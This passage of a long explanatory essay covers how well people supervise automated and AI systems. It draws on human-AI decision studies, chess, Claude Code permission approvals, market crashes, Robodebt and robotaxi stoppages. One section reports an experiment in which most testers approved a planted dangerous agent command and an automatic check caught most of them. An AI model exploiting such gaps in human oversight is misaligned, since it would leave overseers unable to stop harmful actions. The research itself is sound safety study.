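The result depended on which partner that was. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both of them, by 0.46 over the person. When the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, and two of them show both patterns:

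| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews, for example, can't easily tell when the AI has got one wrong.

These results compare the pair with its better member, so they can't show whether there is a valley, which would mean that the pair does worse than it did with a less accurate AI. Suppose a person gets 75% of decisions right alone and 80% with an AI that is 70% accurate. An upgrade raises the AI to 90% and the pair to 86%. A meta-analysis would record a gain before the upgrade, when the pair beat both partners, and a loss after it, when the pair is four points worse than the AI alone. Yet the pair makes fewer mistakes than it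 did before the upgrade, although the firm might do better still by removing the person.

The meta-analysis contains weak evidence against a valley. People gained 0.74 from the AI when it was better than they were at the task, and 0.46 when it was worse. But the two figures come from different experiments on different tasks, and people have more room to improve at tasks they do badly.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). The 0.35 comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, and it falls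 to 0.20 without the outliers.

The shortfall seems to have grown from 0.23 to 0.35, but the margins of error overlap, and the trend isn't steady. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, points out that the 2022–23 studies in the first meta-analysis showed no overall effect. A growing shortfall also wouldn't necessarily mean that the pairs were deciding worse, since the AI could have improved faster than they did.

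### Giving recruiters a better AI

To look for a valley, an experimenter has to vary the AI's quality and keep everything else the same. Dell'Acqua did this with 181 professional recruiters, in the experiment that accompanied the model of effort described earlier. Each recruiter looked at 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so each had a right answer. Recruiters got either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was and had eight practice cases with feedback.

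Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with 20 seconds for those without AI and 19 for those with the 85% AI. Measured by time, recruiters with the better AI made less effort than those with the 75% AI, but the number of clicks recruiters made to open parts of an application hardly differed.

The finding that recruiters decide less accurately with a better AI is much less certain than its reputation suggests. Recruiters made the right decision in 72.3% of cases without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The one-percentage-point difference between the two AIs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

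Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Besides giving different percentages, the recruiters' instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". Collins thinks this wording may have mattered more than the percentages. If so, a firm could keep its recruiters alert by describing a good AI more modestly.

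Even if the one-point drop is real, it is more surprising that the better AI didn't help. Its error rate was 15% instead of 25%, but almost none of that improvement carried over to the final decisions.

### What the recruiters' overrides were worth

The published figures are enough to test whether the recruiters met the override condition described earlier. A supervisor must correct more of the AI's errors than they create by overruling its correct decisions, assuming both kinds of mistake do equal harm.

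Recruiters followed the AI that was 85% accurate in about 73.9% of cases and overrode it in the other 26.1%. They were only deciding whether to interview each applicant, so every override either corrected a wrong recommendation or replaced a right one with a wrong decision. Their accuracy was 74.4%, 10.6 points below the AI's, which means that in every 100 cases they overrode about 18.4 right recommendations and 7.8 wrong ones.

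| AI's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Accuracy together | AI errors repaired per 100 cases | Correct recommendations ruined per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.1% | 75.4% | 23.7 | 23.3 |
| 85% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 7.8 | 18.4 |
| Almost 100% | 84.9% | 84.8% | About 0 | About 15 |

With the 85% AI, p(1 − m) is 7.8% and (1 − p)v is 18.4%, so the condition fails. The recruiters caught about half of the AI's errors, but they also overturned more than a fifth of its far more numerous correct recommendations. They would have broken even if they had overturned only about one in eleven of those. As Collins points out, these recruiters deferred to the AI too little.

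With the 75% AI, the recruiters repaired as many of the AI's decisions as they ruined. That result depends only on the accuracy figures, so it is safer than the estimate of missed failures, for which the averages are probably too rough. The estimate in this row seems to show a large valley, with recruiters missing only 1.3 of the AI's errors per 100 cases with the weaker AI and 7.2 with the better one. But people who were right 72% of the time unaided would then have caught 95% of the weaker AI's errors, which is hard to believe. They would also have agreed with the AI less often than if they had ignored it completely, unless they tended to be right exactly where it was wrong.

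The recruiters with the almost perfect AI overrode it about 15% of the time and were nearly always wrong to do so. According to their instructions, the AI was right in more than 99% of cases.

People may override an AI because they want to look competent, even if it makes them less accurate. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), every worker did better with help from an AI that was 85% accurate, but only 24.7% of them did as well as the AI alone. That share fell to 18.5% when a human resources specialist could see how much workers relied on the AI.

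### Thirteen models and two chatbots

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested thirteen language models, enough to show a trend that a comparison of two can't. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked on tasks from their own professions, either with one of the models or without AI, and experts graded the results out of 7.

For analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had the experts grade what the models produced alone. Their grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. The weakest models scored about 3.5, the same as people without AI, and the best scored more than 6. But people who worked with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so they improved the weakest models' work but made the best models' work worse.

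People's decisions got neither better nor worse as the AI improved. The AI made fewer mistakes with each generation, but people's contribution worsened enough to cancel the improvement. With only a few dozen people per model, the experiment could have missed a moderate rise or fall. Workers also became about 8% faster with each year of progress in the models, so the upgrades were still worth having if saving time mattered.

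The workers seem to have misjudged how good the AI was compared with themselves, or to have asked it for less than the whole job. Laziness doesn't explain this result very well, because a grade of 5 or more doubled a worker's pay and the best models scored above 5 without help. Someone who pasted in the task and submitted the answer unread would probably have earned the bonus more often than the people who edited it.

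*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found a clearer benefit from working with AI. In the study, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two chatbots. People alone got 55.5% right. GPT-4o got 71% right alone and raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, while a small Llama model got only 39% right but still raised it by 16. The chatbots' own scores differed by 32 points, but the gains they gave people differed by only about 8, which could be due to chance. The better chatbot helped at least as much as the weaker one, so this study shows no sign that people decide worse when the AI improves.

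People in these conversations improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. Riedl and Weidmann then analysed an older experiment with 1,621 people in which the AI gave advice and an explanation but people couldn't reply. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. In a conversation, a person can ask the AI to justify a step and notice that the justification makes no sense. If they can't reply, they can only accept or reject the advice, like a supervisor who has to approve a decision quickly.

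### Doctors with AI and AI without doctors

The largest trial of AI-assisted decisions, Sweden's MASAI trial, had a much better result. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the ordinary kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, according to Lund University, an AI marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

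*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) cites earlier results from the same trial, in which radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI.

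The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose in the two years or so after a screening that did not detect them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Kohli reports this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The result met the trial's goal of showing that screening with AI was not more than 20% worse.

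In MASAI, unlike in the recruiter experiment, the AI mostly decided where the radiologists should spend their time. In the 2026 meta-analysis, too, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers warn that comparing experiments this way doesn't prove cause and effect. MASAI tested only one AI, so it can't show whether a better one would have helped more. It also can't show whether the radiologists would read scans less well if they lost the AI, the same worry as with colonoscopy.

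AI can also help by giving people information they didn't have. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes two field experiments in which an AI interviewed job candidates and recruiters read its reports. Candidates whom recruiters shortlisted using these reports passed the final interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone. The margins of error are wide. The benefit was greatest for junior candidates, whose résumés contain the least information. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, by contrast, had an AI that judged the same applications they could read themselves.

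Results in diagnosis look more like those of Dell'Acqua's experiment. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, with half of the doctors using a language model. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, having access to it hardly changed how well doctors did.

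Written cases favour the AI, because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen what to write down. The result also isn't universal. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed trials that compared doctors alone, AI alone and doctors with AI, and found that doctors with AI did not consistently beat AI alone. Clinical documents written with AI were better overall, but 26% to 36% contained factual errors, so it would be premature to remove the doctor from that work.

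### Watching an agent work

Since 2025, many programmers have worked with AI agents that write code, run commands and change files by themselves. Their job has become much closer to that of a pilot watching an autopilot. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before each action that might do harm, which created a record of how often they approved.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article. A high approval rate isn't itself a sign of carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks altogether. Users do reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, so they are still willing to read and disagree when a decision seems to matter.

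People supervise an AI agent differently as they gain experience with it. In an Anthropic study from early 2026, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it at least 750 times. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted by The Greek Courier, notes that part of the change may come from people adjusting a default setting they never liked. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time instead of 5%. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking every step. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent that drifts off course over half an hour, but it is little use against a single command that deletes a database in a second.

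gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People may have intervened less because the agent needed less help or because they had become complacent, and we can't tell which without a count of the errors they let through.

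Anthropic's later experiment did measure errors. In it, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment, and Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. Some of this drop may reflect differences between testers, since people who approve everything quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. Anthropic was about to replace these requests with an automatic check, and the results supported that decision.

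Even so, an 86% miss rate is so high that these testers, like the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages, had little room to get worse. If a new model doing the same work proposed 20% fewer dangerous commands, fewer would get through even if nobody read the requests.

The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Of the 116 it let through, the testers caught 6, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's, so the commands that got past the check tended to get past people too.

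### Mistakes nobody thinks to look for

People who check the AI only on hard tasks save effort but miss any errors it makes on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of each question.

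These figures overstate how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong. They matter for supervision because a correct answer is weaker evidence than it seems that the next one will be correct. A user who checks a few easy answers and finds them all correct could reasonably stop checking, and the AI could then fail on a slightly different version of the same question.

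Some of the remaining failures are easy for a person to see, unlike those in the earlier concern that engineers fix the easy failures first and leave the supervisor with the hard ones. Anyone who looks at the picture can count the mugs, so whether the error gets caught depends almost entirely on whether anyone looks. But people give such tasks to an AI to avoid doing them, and they may be less inclined to check an AI that has just solved a problem they couldn't.

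### What happened to the chess teams

Chess has a longer history of people working with machines that are better than they are. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Access to computers had removed much of Kasparov's advantage, which was calculating better than his opponent.

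For a while, people could still improve on a chess computer's play. In 2005, a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were skilled at deciding which positions the machines should examine more deeply and what to do when the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded in a 2010 essay that weak players who worked well with a computer could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who used one badly. According to the writer Kevin Kelly, teams of people and computers won 53 games in a 2014 freestyle event and computers alone won 42, but those totals mean little without the number of games each side played.

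Chess programs have since become so strong that it is hard to see what a person could correct. In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use any program. Nearly all games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a player who follows a good enough program can't do much better than draw.

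The override condition explains how this can happen even when the supervisor gets no worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program chooses a bad move in one position out of 20, and a player notices and repairs half of these. The team plays better than the program alone as long as the player spoils fewer than one in 38 of its good moves. If a later program errs in one position out of 1,000, and the player still repairs half of its errors, the player must spoil fewer than about one good move in 2,000 for the team to keep its advantage. Few people are that disciplined, so a player who improved on the first program's moves would probably make the second program's results worse.

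None of this amounts to a valley, because a team with a modern program would easily beat a team from 2005, whatever its human members did. Chess is also unusually favorable to the machine, because the rules never change, there are no sensors to fail, and the program is built to play any position it could meet.

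## Why does it matter whether the worst case is bounded?

A valley is guaranteed to end only if there is a limit on the harm from each failure. A chess team that trusts its program too much loses a game, and the next game starts from the usual position. A car crash can kill people, but it rarely causes other crashes across the city, and the road reopens within hours. When a bank fails, other banks may fail, frightened customers can make things worse, and some firms never recover.

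Four properties make a car crash easier to live with than a financial crisis, and a system can have some of them without the others:

| Property | Ordinary car crash | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on harm | A few vehicles and the people near them | Possibly a large share of a country's output |
| Independence | One crash seldom causes another | Banks lend to each other and own similar assets |
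| Repeatable feedback | Thousands of similar crashes every year | A few cases, decades apart, under different rules |
| A known right response | Usually to brake | Economists disagree, for example about rescuing failing firms |

Capping the damage from each failure and keeping failures independent limits how much damage they can do at once. Repeatable feedback and a known response help supervisors learn to deal with them.

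### When crises become rarer but larger

Suppose a crisis happens once in 10 years on average and costs 1% of a year's output. The expected loss is 0.1% of output a year. Now suppose better automation reduces crises to once in 50 years, but each costs 10%. The expected loss doubles to 0.2% a year, because crises are five times rarer but ten times more expensive.

People could easily mistake this for progress. If crises occur at random, the new system has a 67% chance of having none in its first 20 years, compared with 14% for the old system.

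Expected loss also leaves out whether the party that bears the loss can recover. A firm with $400 million in reserve can survive ten losses of $50 million if it has time to rebuild between them, but a single loss of $500 million would bankrupt it.

In practice, crises also differ in size, and the average loss is hard to estimate if the distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme cases are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Height doesn't have a heavy tail, so measuring a thousand people gives a good estimate of the average, but wealth does, and one billionaire can greatly change the average of a group that size.

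Suppose an economy suffers a loss of at least $1 billion once a year, at least $2 billion once in two years, at least $4 billion once in four years, and so on up to a limit of about $1 trillion. Since losses twice as large are half as frequent, each doubling in size adds the same amount to the long-run total. Losses above $32 billion make up about half of that total, yet a 32-year record has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none of them. Raising the limit to $33 trillion would increase the expected loss by about half, but a 32-year record would probably look the same. With no limit, the expected loss in this example would be infinite.

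### When machines fail together

Suppose a thousand machines each fail on one day in a thousand. On average, one machine fails per day, whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, ten or more machines fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. If the machines are identical and always fail for the same reason, none fail on most days, but all thousand fail at once about every 2.7 years.

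If just 1% of each machine's failures come from a fault that stops every machine, and the rest are independent, days with ten or more failures become about 90 times as common as if all failures were independent.

The expected number of failures is the same in all these cases, but the expected harm may differ. Suppose a repair crew can deal with ten failures a day, each causing one unit of harm, and every further failure that day causes five units because the machine stays broken for longer. Over a thousand days, independent machines would cause about 1,000 units of harm and identical ones 4,960.

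### Parameswaran's argument about the economy

Parameswaran thinks finance has been losing its independence and its ability to learn from feedback. In a 2011 essay on Macroresilience, he disputes the economist Amar Bhidé's view that the financial crisis came partly from trusting imperfect models, such as the Black-Scholes-Merton option-pricing formula, over human judgement. He argues that traders knew the formula was wrong and used it mainly to compare one market price with another. They often preferred simple models to more accurate ones because they could see where the simple ones failed.

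In his account, this became harder as banks expanded. They wanted novices and salespeople to price complicated products, but simple models require an expert's judgement. Relying on judgement also makes it easier for a dishonest trader to hide fraud. Banks therefore moved to complex models that a novice can operate about as well as an expert. When such a model fails, neither of them understands why.

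The 2012 essay on Macroresilience also argues that when a government or central bank steadies the whole economy, firms have a reason to avoid risks that would hurt only them and take risks that would hurt everyone, because the authorities are more likely to step in when everyone is in trouble. Small failures become rarer, but large ones become more correlated. People may also respond to each new safeguard by taking more risk, in which case the next catastrophe is as likely as before but larger.

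The 2011 essay warned only that productivity growth might come with a greater risk of rare catastrophes. The 2012 essay predicts that ordinary years will get worse too. Parameswaran describes an economy that alternates between efficient but fragile periods and robust but inefficient ones. After each crisis, people add reserves and backup systems, which cost money in every normal year. He expects both kinds of period to deteriorate over successive cycles.

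The costs of these safeguards can accumulate. If each crisis leads to new safeguards that cost 0.2% of output a year, then after five crises, output in an ordinary year is about 1% lower than it would otherwise have been. But ordinary years get worse in absolute terms only if these costs exceed everything that automation adds in the meantime. Parameswaran gives no figures to show that they do, so this is the weakest part of his argument. The claim that stabilisation makes failures more correlated doesn't depend on it.

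### Can people rehearse a financial crisis?

In the comments on the 2011 essay, a reader called LiminalHack objected to comparing finance with flying. The reader argued that an aircraft can get into trouble in many ways, but these fall into a limited number of basic scenarios that airlines can rehearse. A financial crisis consists of people reacting to each other and to any attempt to stop it. It may have no correct response, unlike a stall, which has one even if the pilot doesn't know it.

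Parameswaran disagreed that anyone could list the emergencies, because a complex aircraft in a complex environment can fail in ways nobody has imagined. When another reader suggested training pilots specifically for crises, he replied that we can train for failures that have already happened, but almost never for the next one.

LiminalHack's own example shows how hard it can be to use a known response. The reader wrote that a pilot in a stall should generally pull back on the stick and add power. The pilot of Flight 447 did roughly this, and it kept the aircraft stalled. A third reader pointed out that the advice was meant for an approaching stall, and asked what to do in a full one.

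Even so, LiminalHack identified a real difference between aircraft and economies. An aircraft responds to its controls in the same way whatever the pilots believe, so engineers can test a procedure in a simulator and teach it to everyone. If a government rescues failing banks, other banks may take more risk because they expect a rescue next time. Parameswaran thinks governments should have let large firms fail much earlier, when the disruption would have been smaller. No simulator can settle whether that would have been better, because it would need to predict how millions of people would respond.

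### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, then recovered about two thirds of the loss before the market closed. Regulators traced the crash to an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's trader could have managed the sale personally but chose an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

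This rule can create a feedback loop. If other traders buy the contracts and quickly resell them, volume rises and the algorithm sells faster, even though nobody new wants to own them. If each contract it sold changed hands about eleven times within a minute, the resulting volume would be enough to keep it selling at the same rate.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the investor sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. Long-term investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 in total, while those adding to their holdings bought only 50,000. At 2:45:28, the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price started to recover, although the algorithm kept selling until 2:51.

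There is little sign that a weakened supervisor caused the crash. The algorithm followed the trader's instruction, which would have been just as dangerous from someone who had never used such software. Closer attention might have stopped the sale sooner, so complacency may have contributed. But most of the damage came from how other traders and their computers reacted.

It was also unclear afterwards how to respond. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the regulators' findings, published almost five months after the crash, contained no specific recommendations for preventing another. An advisory committee was supposed to provide those recommendations.

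### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market's regulator, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

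Knight's order-routing software still contained code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the part that counted how many shares the code had already traded, without testing whether the old code still worked. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once activated the old code. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server ran the old code, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and kept buying and selling. It made 4 million trades from 212 orders.

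Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, sound an alarm or stop trading, and it lagged when trading was heavy. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those too.

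The supervisors did badly, but there is no evidence they had once been better at the job. The SEC blamed missing controls and procedures, and found that a second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Still, the failed repair resembles the clumsy takeovers Bainbridge described.

An automatic cap would probably have helped Knight more than better supervisors would have. Its unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. At the average rate, they would have passed that limit in less than a second, so no person could have enforced it by watching a screen.

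The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), but it didn't start a wider crisis. Some of the money went to other traders, who received better prices than they otherwise would have, so the loss to society was smaller than the loss to Knight. Other investors also lost money, because the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

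### Robodebt

In 2015, the Australian government began Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It relied on *income averaging*, which spreads a person's income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging makes it look as if they earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no job, so the system could demand repayment of benefits they were entitled to.

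The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the method was inaccurate and unlawful. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the commission heard from mothers of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. This differs from complacency or deskilling because the government had removed people from the process, which could cause harm even if the remaining staff could still recognise a wrong debt.

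Plenty of people recognised the problem, but it was difficult to get those in charge to act. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, but the government kept using averaging alone to raise debts until November 2019. In the meantime, tribunals repeatedly ruled against the method and oversight agencies held several inquiries.

Robodebt had repeatable feedback and a known right response, which was to stop relying on averages, but it lacked independence because its notices relied on the same faulty method. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ. If a caseworker could process 50 files a week, 400 caseworkers would have had to make the same mistake to do as much damage. Caseworkers can also follow a bad rule, but some might have questioned it or made exceptions. According to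 iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission called the system "extremely rigid" because it would apply its rules until somebody changed them.

### Limits that people have built

The worst case in a market can be bounded. The five-second pause during the Flash Crash was a *circuit breaker*, a rule that stops trading when prices move too far or too fast. It gave buyers time to return and interrupted the loop in which falling prices caused more selling. But a pause in one market does not protect the others, and a second shortage of buyers developed in individual shares at about the same time.

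Deposit insurance interrupts another loop. If customers fear that a bank will fail, each has a reason to withdraw their money before the others do, and the withdrawals can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. Insured customers have no need to hurry, but they also have less reason to care whether their bank is taking foolish risks, so the insurance creates its own kind of complacency.

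Insurance works best when failures are independent. Suppose a country has 100 banks, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and a fund that can cover three failures a year. If the failures are independent, more than three banks fail in fewer than 2% of years. If the banks always fail together, all 100 fail about once a century, and the fund can cover only three of them.

AI could make failures more correlated if many banks used the same model to approve loans or trade shares. When one bank misjudges its loans, others can buy them at a discount. If all the banks make the same mistake, they may all need to sell at once, which would push prices down further.

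Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula for the risks of automation in finance and other industries:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

The three terms are roughly the failure rate, the miss rate at automation level A, and the average severity of the harm.

But in this formula, automation doesn't affect severity, which is a serious omission for finance. Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second. Someone entering the same wrong orders by hand would have done far less damage before a colleague noticed. For markets, the severity term should also depend on A and on how many other firms use the same system. Heavy tails would make that term hard to estimate.

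Manual systems had severe crises too. Thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, when clerks kept the accounts, before trading algorithms existed. A crisis in an automated market therefore doesn't by itself show that automation made the worst losses larger. We would need to compare the frequency and size of crises before and after automation, but there have been few large ones, and regulation, deposit insurance and central banking changed over the same period.

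### Cars that stop together

The worst case for a fleet of driverless cars is less clearly bounded than for a single car. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 cases of a Waymo car stopping for at least two minutes.

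People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One of these was the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day, but so many asked for help at once that requests backed up and cars waited in the road for an answer. This happened because there were too few remote workers for a day when every car had the same problem, not because the workers had become complacent or lost their skills.

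A backlog like this can appear suddenly. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute indefinitely. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis also caused delays by blocking others. Clearing such a jam requires moving the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

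Waymo has since arranged to notify the whole fleet of a large blackout, so that cars at unlit junctions don't need to request help. This should prevent the same backlog, but one wrong instruction could now affect every car, and the system works only if the cars can receive messages.

A lost connection apparently caused a similar stoppage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. It affected at least 100 driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu, according to a police officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's central computers and followed their safety rule of stopping where they were.

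Stopping may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but when dozens of cars stopped on Wuhan's main roads, they caused severe jams and several rear-end collisions. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026), and the cars' emergency buttons didn't bring help. A draft Chinese safety standard would require cars to cope by themselves when they lose contact with remote staff.

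The consequences also spread to other companies. According to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), regulators told the industry to check its systems, and several robotaxi firms expanded more slowly. In November, Baidu was still restoring its Wuhan service in stages.

Shared software can also repeat a mistake on a smaller scale. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a Californian motorway. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state then banned the company's driverless cars from its motorways, and Waymo suspended all its motorway rides. Waymo said nobody was hurt. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*, reports that Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service a week after the ban because several cars had got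 stuck on flooded streets.

So far, these stoppages are unlikely to outweigh the safety benefits. Waymo's own figures imply that its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles. But that could change if a city came to depend on robotaxis. In an earthquake, the cars could lose their connections just as thousands of people needed to leave, and those who had given up their own cars might have no other way out. The engineer Philip Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), thinks regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

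## What can be done to get through the transition safely?

Designers, employers and regulators can avoid or shorten the stage at which a machine does most of the work but still needs a supervisor, or they can help the supervisor do better. Most of their options affect the miss rate m in the loss formula, N × p × m × c. Some also affect v, the share of the machine's correct decisions that the supervisor spoils.

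| Strategy | What it changes | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Skip supervised automation | Keeps people practised until p is low enough to do without them | Bounded, because people can learn p from experience |
| Automate a limited area, with a safe stop | N, p and c | Bounded, where stopping is safe |
| Have the machine check the person | Replaces m with the machine's own miss rate | Both, if the machine can block an action |
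| Practise, and plant errors in the work | m | Bounded, with failures people can foresee |
| Give one supervisor many machines | m | Bounded, with independent failures |
| Show the machine's state and confidence | m and v | Both, if there is time to look |
| Organise for doubt | Lowers m but may raise v | Both, if there is time to check |

### Skipping the middle

*To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) recommends a *cliff-edge principle*, under which people keep control of a task until a machine can do all of it with perfect reliability. That way, no one has to take over from a machine while out of practice. Manufacturers would hold back even features that mostly work, except those for small sub-tasks that need little thought or are beyond human ability, such as a car's stability control.

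Waiting for a nearly perfect machine loses lives that an imperfect one would have saved in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated this loss for self-driving cars in 500 possible futures, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. In every future they modeled, early introduction saved more lives in the long run, and in most it also saved more in the near term.

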